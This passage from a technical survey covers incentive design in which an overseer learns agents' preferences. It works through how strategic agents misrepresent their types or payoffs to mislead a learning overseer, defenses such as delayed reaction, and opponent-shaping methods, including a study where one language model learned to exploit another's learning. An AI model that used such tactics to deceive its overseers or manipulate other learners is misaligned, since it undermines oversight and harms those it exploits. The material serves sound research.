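The externality is the cost that a small increase in $x_i$ imposes on everyone other than agent $i$. Once the charge equals the externality, the agent faces the full social cost of its action. Any point where both the charges and the agents' behaviour stop changing is therefore socially optimal.

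As an example that is not in the paper, suppose two factories each choose an output between 0 and 1. A factory earns $x_i - x_i^2/2$ before charges, and together they cause pollution damage of $(x_1+x_2)^2/2$. Each factory's externality is $x_1+x_2$. Each factory produces 1 without a charge and $1-p$ with a charge of $p$ per unit. The best output is 1/3 each, which requires a charge of 2/3.

If the overseer set the charge equal to the latest externality each time the factories had adapted, the charge would never reach 2/3. A charge of 0 leads to a total output of 2, so the next charge is 2, which stops all production and returns the charge to 0. If the overseer moves the charge only a fifth of the way towards the latest externality each time, it goes from 0 to 0.40, 0.56 and 0.62, and approaches 2/3.

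Maheshwari and colleagues prove convergence under conditions on the game, the step sizes and the agents. For any fixed charges, the game must have exactly one Nash equilibrium, which can't change abruptly when the charges do. The social cost must be strictly convex, and the charges and actions must remain bounded. The overseer's updates must also be ones that would lead to the optimal charges if the agents had time to reach equilibrium after every change, which is true of the factories when the steps are small.

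Let $\gamma_k$ be the size of the agents' learning steps. Both $\beta_k$ and $\gamma_k$ must shrink slowly enough that learning doesn't stall before it reaches the optimum, but quickly enough for random errors to average out. The ratio $\beta_k/\gamma_k$ must also approach zero, which makes the charges look almost constant to the agents. For example, with $\gamma_k = k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k = k^{-0.9}$, the ratio is about 0.13 after 1,000 steps and 0.016 after a million.

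The overseer doesn't need to know which learning rule the agents use, as long as that rule would bring them to the equilibrium from any starting point if the charges stayed fixed. But it needs some idea of how fast they learn, because they choose $\gamma_k$. It must also be able to measure the externalities, which is easy for the factories because their externality depends only on the pollution. In road networks, it needs only the traffic flows and how congestion slows each road. Maheshwari and colleagues proved that tolls on these networks converge if they start close enough to the optimal tolls.

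Many earlier designs instead adjust charges in the direction that most reduces social cost, but an overseer that does this can get stuck. If the toll on one road is so high that everyone already avoids it, a small reduction changes nothing, so the overseer does not lower it. Maheshwari and colleagues give an example with two roads in which almost every point where such updates stop is suboptimal. Their own rule would lower the toll, because an empty road has little or no externality.

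The proof assumes that agents respond only to current behaviour and current charges, and don't try to influence later charges. A factory that looked further ahead would notice that the charge eventually equals total output. If both factories took this into account and cared about the future almost as much as the present, each would produce 1/4 instead of 1/3, and the charge would settle at 1/2. Each factory's profit would rise from about 0.056 to 0.094, but total welfare, after subtracting the pollution damage, would fall by about 6%. Waiting longer between updates makes cutting output to lower later charges less attractive to agents that discount the future.

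### Probing for the agents' preferences

Some designs from 2026 assume that the agents reach their best response or equilibrium immediately, so the overseer can change the incentives every round and only the overseer has to learn. These designs are called no-regret because the overseer's average result approaches that of an overseer who knew the agents' preferences from the start. The term does not refer to how the agents learn.

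*Adaptive Incentive Design with Regret Minimization* (Vasileiou, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) begins with agents whose costs depend only on their own actions. At an agent's best response, a small change in its action no longer lowers its total cost, so its own marginal cost and the charge must add to zero. The overseer can therefore learn the agent's marginal cost at one point from each response, unless the agent is at the limit of what it can do. A single factory from the previous example would produce 0.8 at a charge of 0.2, and 0.4 at a charge of 0.6. If the overseer knows that marginal cost changes linearly with output, it can calculate from these two responses that a charge of 2/3 will reduce output to 1/3.

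Real observations are noisy, so the overseer needs many of them, at sufficiently different charges. If it always used its current best estimate, it would see almost the same response each time and could hardly distinguish the slope of the line from its height. It therefore alternates between random charges, which it uses to learn how the agents respond, and the charges that look best so far. The total squared distance between the agents' actions and the desired ones then grows no faster than about $t^{2/3}\log t$ over $t$ rounds, so the average per round shrinks to zero. The proof requires the noise to be independent of the agents' responses. Vasileiou and colleagues call the assumption of an immediate best response idealised.

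*A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) extends the method to games in which agents affect one another's costs. The agents now have to play each round's Nash equilibrium, which a convexity condition makes unique. The overseer must know that marginal costs are polynomials up to a certain degree, and the desired actions can't be at the limit of what the agents can do. Under these conditions, the overseer's estimates improve at a rate of $t^{-1/2}$, and the sum of the squared differences between actual and optimal social cost grows no faster than about $t^{1/2}\log t$. A variant that repeats each charge several times achieves the same rates when random disturbances affect the agents' costs and thus their behaviour.

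*Adaptive Incentive Design for Linear-Quadratic Dynamic Games* covers games with a changing state, such as the level of pollution shared by several countries. Play is divided into seasons, and at the start of each one the overseer announces payments that depend on the state and the agents' actions. The agents play that season's equilibrium, and the overseer updates its estimates from noisy records of what happened. The overseer also adds random variation to the payments, which it reduces over time. If the overseer knows how actions change the state, and the game has a unique equilibrium from every starting state, behaviour converges to the social optimum and the average difference between taxes collected and subsidies paid shrinks to zero.

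These methods assume that the agents adapt instantly, so the overseer doesn't have to slow down as it does in the two-timescale design. The overseer is still the slower side and remains the leader. The methods also assume that the agents treat every round or season as a separate game, so the convergence proofs don't cover farsighted agents that mislead the overseer about their costs.

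## Agents that know how the overseer learns

An overseer that infers the agents' preferences from their behaviour gives them a reason to act as if they had different ones. An agent that does this loses something in every round, because it has to keep acting against its real preferences. Güçlü and colleagues compare this loss with the gain from misleading the overseer, in a model with one agent whose private type $\zeta$ the overseer doesn't know.

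### A shared task

One way to picture the model is as a task of size $\zeta$ that the overseer and the agent share. The overseer contributes $u$ and the agent contributes $v$, and both suffer from whatever remains undone. A parameter $\beta$ sets how much the overseer cares about the agent's effort. With $\beta = 1$, the costs in one round are

$$\text{agent: } (\zeta-u-v)^2+v^2, \qquad \text{overseer: } (\zeta-u-v)^2+2u^2+v^2.$$

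If the overseer knew $\zeta$ and could choose both contributions, it would choose $u = 0.2\zeta$ and $v = 0.4\zeta$. It can get the same result without controlling the agent, by announcing that it will contribute $0.2z$, where $z$ is its estimate of the agent's type. The agent's myopic best response is then $0.5\zeta - 0.1z$, which equals $0.4\zeta$ if the estimate is correct.

| Overseer's estimate | Overseer contributes | Agent contributes | Agent's cost | Overseer's cost |
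|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\zeta$ (correct) | $0.2\zeta$ | $0.4\zeta$ | $0.32\zeta^2$ | $0.40\zeta^2$ |
| $2\zeta$ | $0.4\zeta$ | $0.3\zeta$ | $0.18\zeta^2$ | $0.50\zeta^2$ |
| $5\zeta$ | $\zeta$ | 0 | 0 | $2\zeta^2$ |

The agent would most like the overseer to believe that the agent's type is $5\zeta$. The overseer would then do the whole task and incur five times the cost it incurs with a correct estimate.

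### What pretending costs

The overseer sees the agent's contribution with some random noise. Since it knows the formula for the best response, it can work back from each observation to a value of $\zeta$. If the agent contributes $m$ more than its best response, this value is too high by $2m$ on average. The agent's cost for the round becomes

$$2m^2 + 0.02\,(z-5\zeta)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from the distortion, and the second is what the agent loses because the estimate differs from the one it prefers.

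To pass for type $5\zeta$, the agent would have to add $2\zeta$ in every round, which would cost it $8\zeta^2$ per round and save only $0.32\zeta^2$. A small distortion does lower the agent's total cost, because the cost of distorting grows with $m^2$ and the benefit grows with $m$. Suppose the overseer averages its observations and the agent adds the same amount in every round. Güçlü and colleagues don't discuss this case, but the formulas above give $\zeta/13$ as the best amount for the agent, and the overseer's estimate settles about 15% too high. The agent's cost falls from $0.320\zeta^2$ to $0.308\zeta^2$, while the overseer's rises from $0.400\zeta^2$ to $0.414\zeta^2$.

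The agent can do a little better by distorting more at the start, because early observations stay in the average for longer. In a game of 1,000 rounds, a distortion of $m$ in the first round raises the later estimates by about $13m$ in total, compared with about $0.2m$ for the same distortion in round 900.

### Regret under a manipulation budget

In this example the overseer loses about $0.014\zeta^2$ per round for as long as the game lasts. To find out when such losses fade, Güçlü and colleagues give the agent a manipulation budget $C_T$, which limits how much its distortions can cost it in total over $T$ rounds. With $\beta = 1$, the expected sum of all the $2m^2$ terms can't exceed $C_T$. The overseer's regret is its extra cost compared with an overseer that knows $\zeta$ from the start. For the best possible learning rule, facing the type that is worst for it, regret grows at the rate

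$$\max\{\log T,\ \min\{C_T, T\}\}.$$

Over a million rounds, ignoring constant factors, regret without manipulation is about 14, the natural logarithm of a million. This regret comes only from noise. After $t$ observations the squared error of the estimate is about $1/t$, and over $T$ rounds these errors add up to about $\log T$. A manipulation budget of 5 doesn't change that rate, but a budget of 1,000 raises regret to about 1,000, or 0.001 per round. Raising the budget beyond $T$ makes no further difference, because the agent wouldn't want to spend more. The overseer's average loss therefore shrinks to zero only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

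A simple rule achieves this rate. The overseer averages the values of $\zeta$ it infers from its observations and keeps the estimate within the range of types it considers possible. It doesn't need to know the agent's budget. But the model doesn't explain where the budget comes from. In the example above, the agent chose to use about $0.012\zeta^2$ per round, so its total use grows in proportion to $T$. Unless something outside the model restrains such an agent, the overseer's loss persists.

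### Why no learning rule does better

The proof that no rule can beat this rate rests on imitation. Suppose an overseer had very low regret against every type. It would then estimate types 1 and 1.1 accurately, and neither would distort its actions much. But type 1 can pass for type 1.1 by contributing 0.05 more in every round. Both types then produce the same actions, so no learning rule can tell them apart, and the overseer takes both for type 1.1. This costs type 1

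$$2 \times 0.05^2 = 0.005$$

per round, and gains it

$$0.02\,(4^2 - 3.9^2) \approx 0.016.$$

When an overseer accurately distinguishes similar types, one type benefits from imitating the other. Type 1 would therefore distort its actions, which contradicts the assumption that it doesn't.

The budget $C_T$ limits how far apart the two types can be. An agent that imitates a type at distance $\Delta$ loses $\Delta^2/2$ per round, so it can stay within the budget for $T$ rounds if $\Delta$ is at most $\sqrt{2C_T/T}$. An overseer that confuses types this far apart makes errors of order $\Delta$, so it loses order $\Delta^2$ per round and order $C_T$ over the whole game.

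The result covers every learning rule that uses only past observations, and agents whose manipulation is only approximately optimal. The $\log T$ part needed a separate argument because an agent's distortions depend on its type, so they could in principle reveal what it is trying to hide. Güçlü and colleagues proved that this information can't bring the worst-case regret below order $\log T$.

### When manipulation helps the overseer

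Manipulation can even reduce the overseer's regret if the overseer's learning rule is biased. In an example with $\beta = 1.5$, the overseer uses only the latest observation and scales it wrongly, so its estimate averages $0.46\zeta$. The agent wants an estimate of $3\zeta$, so it pushes the estimate up, which also brings the estimate closer to the true value.

Manipulation by the agent can help the overseer only slightly. With types of 1 or −1, the overseer's regret is 0.1461 per round without manipulation and 0.1457 if the agent can spend 0.0003 per round on it. At 0.01 per round, regret rises to 0.1546 because the distortions also harm the overseer directly. By the paper's formula, manipulation can lower regret by at most about 0.3%, and it does harm once the agent spends more than about 0.0012 per round. With $\beta = 2$, any amount does harm. An overseer that scaled its observations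 correctly and averaged them would do far better than one that relied on the agent to correct its bias.

*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes a larger benefit. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player −1 and mutual defection gives each −2. The leader would normally expect the follower to defect, and would defect too. If the follower acts as if it preferred to cooperate with a cooperator, the leader can safely commit to cooperating, and both get −1.

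### Agents that act on false payoffs

Earlier theory was more pessimistic about the overseer's prospects. In its models, the overseer learns the agent's payoffs and then commits to the best strategy against an agent with those payoffs. The agent can mislead the overseer by consistently acting as if it had different payoffs.

*Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan et al., 2020) gives an example in which an agent gains at the overseer's expense by acting as if its payoffs were different. The agent has a safe action worth 0.1 to it and a risky action worth 1 if the overseer chooses its second option and 0 if the overseer chooses its first. The overseer earns 1 if it chooses its first option and the agent takes the risk, and 0 otherwise. The overseer therefore chooses its first option as often as it can without making the agent play safe, which is 90% of the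 time. The overseer then earns 0.9 and the agent 0.1. But if the agent acts as if the safe action were worth 0.99, the overseer can choose its first option only 1% of the time, so the agent earns 0.99 and the overseer 0.01.

Birmpas and colleagues proved that an agent can bring about any outcome that gives the overseer at least its maximin value, the most the overseer can guarantee itself whatever the agent does. The agent acts as if it would hurt the overseer in response to any strategy except the one that leads to the outcome the agent wants, so that outcome looks best to the overseer. The overseer is therefore guaranteed only its maximin value, which is zero in the example.

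An agent can mislead an overseer that learns only from its own results without misrepresenting its payoffs outright. *Decentralized Online Learning in General-Sum Stackelberg Games* (Yu and Chen, 2024) uses the following payoffs, with the overseer's listed first.

| | Agent: $b_1$ | Agent: $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Overseer: $a_1$ | 0.3, 0.1 | 0.1, 0.05 |
| Overseer: $a_2$ | 0.2, 1 | 0.3, 0.1 |

An agent that always gives its myopic best response chooses $b_1$. The overseer learns that $a_1$ gives it 0.3 and $a_2$ gives it 0.2, so it settles on $a_1$, and the agent gets 0.1. Suppose the agent instead answers $a_1$ with $b_2$. The agent loses 0.05 each time, but the overseer finds that $a_1$ gives it only 0.1 and switches to $a_2$. The agent then gets 1 in every round.

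Yu and Chen conclude that an agent that sees only its own rewards does best by responding honestly, because it can't work out which responses would mislead the overseer. This seems too reassuring, since an agent could answer $a_1$ with $b_2$ for a while and notice that the overseer chooses $a_2$ more often. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Manipulate a Commitment Optimizer*, proved that an agent that starts without knowing the overseer's payoffs can learn its best manipulation from a moderate number of interactions. Their model makes this easy, though, because the overseer treats each change in the agent's behaviour as the arrival of a new agent.

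Payments are open to the same problem. *Learning in Repeated Multi-Objective Stackelberg Games with Payoff Manipulation* (2025) studies a leader that gives up part of its own payoff to influence a follower whose preferences it is still learning. The method assumes honest responses, but the paper notes that the follower could refuse an offer in order to get a higher one.

Some of what an agent gains by knowing how the overseer learns is only the usual advantage of moving first. The agent can get that advantage against any no-regret overseer by repeating one well-chosen strategy. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) therefore calls a learning rule manipulable only if, in some game, a player facing it can keep earning more than a first mover would.

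### Designing for dishonest agents

An overseer that expects imitation can plan for it. Gan and colleagues describe a ranger who can guard only one of two conservation areas, and a poacher whose payoffs depend on market prices. If the area is unguarded, a type A poacher gains 3 from area 1 or 1/3 from area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 from either. Both types lose 1 if the ranger is there, and the two types are equally likely.

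The ranger does best by guarding area 1 three quarters of the time against type A and half the time against type B. Either poacher then breaks even. But a type A poacher that acts like type B faces the patrol meant for type B, and earns 1 on average in area 1. If the ranger ignores this possibility, its average payoff falls from 0.25 to 0.

To prevent this, the ranger can guard area 1 very slightly more than half the time against type B, so that a real type B poacher prefers area 2. A type A poacher pretending to be type B would then also have to go to area 2 and would lose 1/3 on average, so it does better by being honest. The ranger's average payoff is then 0.2475, almost what it would be if both types were always honest.

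The small change works because the ranger knows which types are possible and what each one wants. Gan and colleagues proved that, in general, finding even an approximately best policy against dishonest agents is computationally intractable, although the problem is easy when agents are honest. The dishonest case becomes tractable if the overseer can randomise over whole strategies for each type and restricts itself to policies under which agents gain nothing by lying.

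### Personalised subsidies

Araldo, Mayer and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* that earlier work exaggerated the danger because it let the agent adopt a false profile without giving anything up. Their regulator pays people to choose a greener option, such as cycling, and pays more to those who need more persuading, so a keen cyclist would like to pass for a driver. But the regulator judges people by their past choices, so the cyclist would have to drive more often than they want to.

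Araldo and colleagues split the agent's advantage in each round into the gain from receiving higher subsidies and the cost of making choices it doesn't like. People choose with some randomness, so the regulator picks the profile that best fits their choices so far. Let $R$ be the difference between what the highest and the lowest subsidy are worth to the agent while it imitates another profile. Let $K$ measure how easily the regulator can tell the two profiles apart from one choice. The gain in round $t$ is then at most

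$$R\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(t-1)K}.$$

If imitation costs the agent at least $c$ per round, it can't pay in any round before

$$t = 1+\frac{2}{K}\left(\frac{c}{R}\right)^2.$$

For example, suppose an honest agent would choose the green option 60% of the time and the profile it imitates would choose it 50% of the time. $K$ is then about 0.02, and if $c$ is half of $R$, imitation can't benefit the agent in the first 25 rounds. If the honest agent would choose the green option 90% of the time and $c/R$ stayed the same, $K$ would be about 0.37 and the guarantee would cover only two rounds. In practice, $c$ is also larger when the imitated profile is less like the agent's own. A regulator that struggles to tell people apart thus sets less accurate subsidies, but its uncertainty also discourages manipulation.

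Araldo and colleagues tested this with simulated travellers based on data from London. The regulator paid people £0.10 to cycle if they preferred public transport, £0.90 if they preferred driving, and nothing if they already preferred cycling. Honest cyclists did better than those who imitated others when the regulator had to infer profiles from choices, but imitators gained when it accepted any profile immediately.

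The general guarantee holds only for a limited number of rounds, although the same inequalities show that an agent never gains from imitation if $c$ exceeds $R$. Araldo and colleagues also assume that an agent picks one profile and keeps to it. An agent that planned ahead could imitate a driver for a while, then return to cycling until its subsidy fell.

The number of possible types explains much of the contrast with Güçlü and colleagues. An agent may have to give up a lot to imitate even the nearest of three profiles, but when types vary continuously, there is always one close enough that the agent gains more than it loses by pretending.

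### Reacting late

The main general remedy is to make the overseer react late. Haghtalab and colleagues call a learning rule $D$-delayed if an agent's action can't affect the overseer's choices until $D$ rounds later. Suppose the agent's payoff in each round lies between 0 and 1 and its discount factor is $\gamma$. Seen from the current round, everything the agent can influence is then worth at most

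$$\gamma^D+\gamma^{D+1}+\dots = \frac{\gamma^D}{1-\gamma}.$$

An agent that maximises its discounted total will therefore never give up more than this amount in the current round. To keep the amount below 0.01, the overseer needs a delay of 66 rounds if $\gamma = 0.9$ and 917 rounds if $\gamma = 0.99$.

The buyer from the background section gives up 2 by refusing a price of 8, so that the seller will lower it to 5 for good. If the price falls only after $D$ rounds, the buyer's gain from the lower price is worth $3\gamma^D/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a delay of 26 rounds makes this gain less than 2, so the buyer is better off buying at 8. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the seller needs a delay of 499 rounds to make refusing a loss for the buyer.

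The overseer can also work in batches, learning from its observations only when a batch ends. An action near the end of a batch would still affect the next one almost immediately. The overseer can avoid this by running two copies of its learning rule on alternate batches, so that a full batch passes before what one copy observes affects its choices. Haghtalab and colleagues proved that using two copies at most doubles the regret.

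The argument also holds when one agent leaves the game and another takes its place, as long as all of them discount the future at this rate. But a delay limits only what agents can gain through the overseer, and they may still gain by influencing one another directly.

### Learning from answers that are slightly wrong

Even with a delay, an agent may depart slightly from its best response, so the overseer has to learn in a way that tolerates small errors. Suppose a seller wants to find out how much a buyer values an item, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the buyer is honest, the seller could offer the item at 0.5, then at 0.75 or 0.25 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. A single false answer would permanently confine this search to the wrong half of the range.

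In the version by Haghtalab and colleagues, if the buyer accepts a price of 0.5, the seller concludes only that the buyer's value is at least 0.25. Each answer removes a quarter of the range instead of half, so narrowing the range to 0.01 takes 17 test prices instead of 7. The margin shrinks with the range, and the delays grow longer to match. While it waits, the seller offers a price slightly below the lowest value it still considers possible. The buyer has no reason to refuse this price, so the seller gives up little income during the delay.

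In other games, a small departure from the best response can change the overseer's payoff a lot. An attacker who is almost indifferent between two targets may choose either, and the overseer may care very much which one. The attacker makes such errors only when nearly indifferent.

Haghtalab and colleagues designed a search for this case. When the attacker chooses a target, the overseer concludes that the best defence must protect that target at least as well as the current defence does, within a small margin for error. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, whereas in the best earlier method it grew with the cube of the number of targets. The search is efficient because the defence that is best for the overseer also leaves the attacker with the lowest payoff, so one search covers all targets.

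### The price of delay

The simplest way to add a delay is to run $D$ separate copies of a learning rule in turn. Each copy acts only once every $D$ rounds and learns nothing from the others, so regret can be up to $D$ times as high. Haghtalab and colleagues avoid most of this extra regret in some games by having the learner keep using the best strategy found so far during the delay.

The table gives the order of the overseer's regret after $T$ rounds, leaving out constants and some logarithmic factors. The quantity $T_\gamma = 1/(1-\gamma)$ measures how far ahead the agent looks. It is 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 for $\gamma = 0.99$.

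| Task | Agent considers only the current round | Farsighted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Price an item for a buyer whose value is fixed | $\log\log T$ | $\log T + T_\gamma$ |
| Price an item for a buyer whose value varies at random | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T + T_\gamma$ |
| Protect $n$ targets | $n\log T$ | $n(\log T + T_\gamma)$ |
| Classify agents by $d$ features they can alter | $\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ | $T_\gamma^{1/4}\sqrt d\,T^{3/4}$ |

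In the first three tasks, the agent's patience adds a fixed amount to the regret, which matters less as the game goes on. With randomly varying values, a million rounds and $\gamma = 0.99$, it adds 100 to a regret of 1,000. In the classification task, patience multiplies the regret, by about 3.2 with the same $\gamma$ and number of rounds. For general games with a finite number of actions, the regret bound is also multiplied by $T_\gamma$, and one of its terms contains $T_\gamma^2$.

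Earlier results that Haghtalab and colleagues cite imply that every pricing method has regret at least of order $\log\log T + T_\gamma$ against a farsighted buyer with a fixed value.

The overseer also has to know $\gamma$ to choose the right delay. If it doesn't, it can run several searches in parallel with delays of 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on. Searches with short delays may give false results, because the agent still has a reason to mislead the overseer. When results conflict, the overseer relies on the searches with longer delays. In the pricing task with a fixed value and in the protection task, the agent's patience then multiplies a factor of $\log T$ instead of being added to it. Haghtalab and colleagues leave open whether an overseer can avoid this extra loss. They also ask whether it would do better with random delays, or with differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single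 action has much influence.

### Very patient agents

The necessary delay increases with the agent's patience and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the overseer needs a delay of 11,508 rounds to keep the possible gain below 0.01, so in a game of 10,000 rounds it would never use what it had learned. A long delay also slows the overseer's response to real changes in demand, which these pricing models leave out.

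In Güçlü and colleagues' paper, the agent doesn't discount, so it values a benefit far in the future as much as one in the next round. Their lower bound applies to every learning rule that uses only past observations, including rules that react late. If the agent's budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, no delay can bring the overseer's average loss to zero.

Discounting changes this even without a deliberate delay. The following estimate combines the two models and doesn't come from either paper. When the overseer averages all its observations, a distortion of $m$ in round $t$ changes each later estimate by at most about $2m/t$, so the overseer reacts less and less to any one action. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\beta = 1$, the agent's best distortion in a late round is about $0.72\zeta/t$, which falls below 1% of $\zeta$ after 72 rounds. The total loss from its distortions stays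 bounded however long the game lasts, and the overseer's regret grows only as $\log T$. With $\gamma = 0.999$, the best distortion takes about 8,000 rounds to fall below 1% of $\zeta$.

Haghtalab and colleagues assume that the agent discounts future payoffs and the overseer doesn't, so the overseer is more patient than the agent. Chen and colleagues note that their model resembles the reverse case, in which a patient agent first explores how a less patient overseer responds and then exploits what it has learned.

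## Agents that shape the learning of others

An agent that misleads an overseer is influencing a learner, and it can also influence the other agents in its game if they are learning. An opponent shaper does this deliberately, to win their cooperation or to exploit them. Shapers complicate the overseer's task because a payment that leaves every best response unchanged can still change what a shaper does.

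### Anticipating the other agent's next step

The early method from *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, known as LOLA, maximises agent 1's value after agent 2's next naive learning step, $\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\nabla_2V^2$, where $\eta$ is agent 2's step size. If the step is small, this value is approximately

$$V^1(\theta^1,\theta^2+\Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2V^1)^T\,\nabla_2V^2.$$

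Agent 1 now differentiates with respect to its own parameters. By the product rule, the second term gives two parts. One comes from agent 1's influence on $\nabla_2V^2$, the direction in which agent 2 learns. The other comes from its influence on $\nabla_2V^1$, and LOLA drops this part to concentrate on shaping. Agent 1 therefore follows

$$\nabla_1V^1 + \eta\,(\nabla_2V^1)^T\,\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2.$$

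A naive learner would follow only the first term. In the second term, $\nabla_1\nabla_2V^2$ measures how agent 1's behaviour changes agent 2's incentive, and $\nabla_2V^1$ measures how much a change in agent 2's behaviour benefits agent 1. Baumann's overseer uses the same construction with welfare in place of $V^1$.

In the one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the second term is zero because agent 2 gains 1 by defecting whatever agent 1 does. A LOLA agent then learns to defect like any naive learner. In the repeated game, an agent can respond to its partner's last action, which changes what the partner gains by cooperating.

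The original LOLA experiments used a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. Over 50 training runs, pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98 per round. Pairs of LOLA agents averaged −1.06 and played tit-for-tat 81% of the time. That figure was 66% when they had to estimate the gradients from play.

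Both agents benefited even when only one of them used LOLA. The LOLA agent earned −1.28 and its naive partner −1.54. An agent that anticipated its partner's LOLA step earned −1.17 against a LOLA agent, less than the −1.04 that a second LOLA agent would have earned. The researchers took this as a sign that LOLA might be hard to exploit, but left open what an opponent could do with search methods that don't rely on gradients.

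### A payment that stops being neutral

The Stag Hunt from the background section shows how a payment can preserve every equilibrium and still change what a shaper learns. The calculation does not come from a published source. Let $p$ and $q$ be the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt stag, and suppose each agent adjusts its own probability directly. Their payoffs are

$$V^1 = 1-p+2q+2pq, \qquad V^2 = 1-q+2p+2pq.$$

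Suppose both probabilities are 0.25 and agent 2's step size is 0.1. If agent 1 is naive, its gradient is $2q-1 = -0.5$, so it moves toward hare. A LOLA agent adds

$$0.1 \times (2+2p) \times 2 = 0.1 \times 2.5 \times 2 = 0.5,$$

which brings its gradient to 0. What it would lose by hunting stag more often equals what it expects to gain by making stag more attractive to its partner.

Now the overseer adds 1 to agent 1's reward whenever agent 2 hunts stag. Agent 1's own action doesn't affect this bonus in the current round, so the best responses and equilibria don't change. The naive gradient is still −0.5. But a change in agent 2's behaviour is now worth 3.5 to agent 1 instead of 2.5, so the LOLA term rises to 0.7 and the gradient becomes +0.2. If the part of the derivative that LOLA drops were included, the bonus would change the gradient from −0.1 to +0.1.

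For two naive learners that start with equal probabilities, the threshold for reaching the joint stag hunt is one half with or without the payment. For two LOLA agents with a step size of 0.1, the threshold is 0.25, and paying both agents lowers it to 1/6.

A single shaper with a naive partner needs a larger payment. If both agents take steps of 0.1 from the same starting point, a payment of 1 moves agent 1 toward hunting stag for three steps, but the partner keeps moving toward hunting hare, and agent 1 then turns back. With a payment of 3, agent 1's gradient stays positive even if the partner almost always hunts hare. Agent 1 eventually hunts stag more than half the time, and the partner follows. The overseer pays little while the partner mostly hunts hare, and it can withdraw the payment once both agents hunt stag.

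The same payment can do harm in another game. Its effect depends on how much more the partner gains from cooperating when the shaper cooperates than when the shaper defects. This difference is 2 in the Stag Hunt and 0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In Chicken, with the payoffs that Baumann and colleagues used, it is −1.5, because the partner gains from cooperating only when the shaper is likely to defect. Paying the shaper for its partner's cooperation in Chicken therefore makes the shaper defect more.

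Bonuses built from a fixed potential function avoid this problem if the agents follow exact gradients. These bonuses shift agent 1's expected total reward by a constant, which doesn't affect the LOLA gradient. Agents that learn from experience don't have exact gradients, so a shaper that considers a whole course of learning could still exploit the bonuses.

### A game played over whole learning runs

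LOLA anticipates one learning step by the other agent and requires a model of how that agent learns. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* replaced the derivative with trial and error in a longer game, in which each move is a full episode of the original game. The shaper, M-FOS, observes both agents' current strategies, chooses its own strategy for the next episode and collects that episode's reward. The other agent then takes a learning step. In the matrix games, a run lasted 100 learning steps, after which the shaper faced a new opponent with a random strategy. M-FOS learned a rule for choosing strategies to maximise its total reward over a run.

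The table gives average rewards per round in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs as in the LOLA experiments.

| First agent and second agent | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Naive and naive | −1.98 | −1.98 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.30 | −1.52 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.09 | −1.09 |
| M-FOS and naive | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS and LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |
| M-FOS and M-FOS | −1.01 | −1.01 |

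Against M-FOS, the naive learner did worse than it would have by always defecting, which guarantees a score of at least −2. M-FOS played tit-for-tat until the learner cooperated, then alternated between defecting and a strategy close to extortion, in which a player makes it worthwhile for its partner to cooperate but keeps most of the gain. The naive learner adjusted in steps too small to keep up with these changes.

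M-FOS also exploited LOLA, but only when the researchers trained M-FOS by evolutionary search. When they trained it with a standard reinforcement learning method, the two agents earned −1.03 and −1.02, about what mutual cooperation would earn.

LOLA agents also failed badly against each other in a version of Chicken where each agent receives −100 for a collision, averaging −85.96. Each agent goes straight to teach its opponent to swerve, because its learning rule treats the opponent as a naive learner that will give way.

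Khan and colleagues later simplified M-FOS into Shaper, which uses one network whose memory carries over between episodes. *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) applied Shaper to longer games in which a single choice can take many actions to carry out. The paper also identified a fundamental problem in the Coin Game, a common test for shaping methods. This problem is a reason to give results from that game less weight.

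### Shaping between language models

In October 2025, Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted these methods to language models. Both agents were copies of Gemma 2 with two billion parameters. They played five episodes of 20 rounds in each of five parallel games. One agent, the naive learner, updated its parameters after every episode, and the other, the shaper, updated only after all five. The shaper's prompt listed the last round's actions and how often each combination of actions had occurred so far, so its only information about the other model's learning came from that model's behaviour.

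In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the learner ended up with almost nothing, although always defecting would have guaranteed it at least 1 per round. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady long enough to keep the learner cooperating, and finally let it decline slowly. In Chicken, where two naive learners averaged 2 each, the shaper earned 2.98 and the learner 1.01. The shaper started going straight early in training, and the learner learned to swerve.

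The shaper had more information than the learner, so the researchers checked whether this alone explained its success. They gave one of two naive learners a count of the actions so far in the current episode. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both agents still ended up defecting. In Chicken, the informed agent earned 2.60 on average, but only 1.00 when relabeling the actions made its opponent more aggressive at the start. A shaper earned almost 3 against the same opponent.

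In another experiment, the researchers raised the shaper's own payoff for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 3 to 6 and left the other model's payoffs unchanged. The pair learned to cooperate, and the other model earned 2.86 per round. An overseer may therefore be able to change what a whole group learns by giving one shaper in it extra reward. The researchers also considered giving the shaper the sum of both payoffs, but this makes it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while the other model defects.

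These agents chose between two words and couldn't negotiate. The study also tested only one small model, so it doesn't show whether larger models are better at shaping or harder to shape.

### Helping those who have helped

LOLA's second derivatives are too expensive to compute for a large network. Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a cheaper way to shape others. Their method uses advantages. Agent $i$'s advantage $A^i_t$ is how much better its prospects are after the actions in round $t$ than it expected beforehand. The method assumes that the other agent chooses an action more often the more valuable that action is to it. Agent 1 then learns as if its own advantage were

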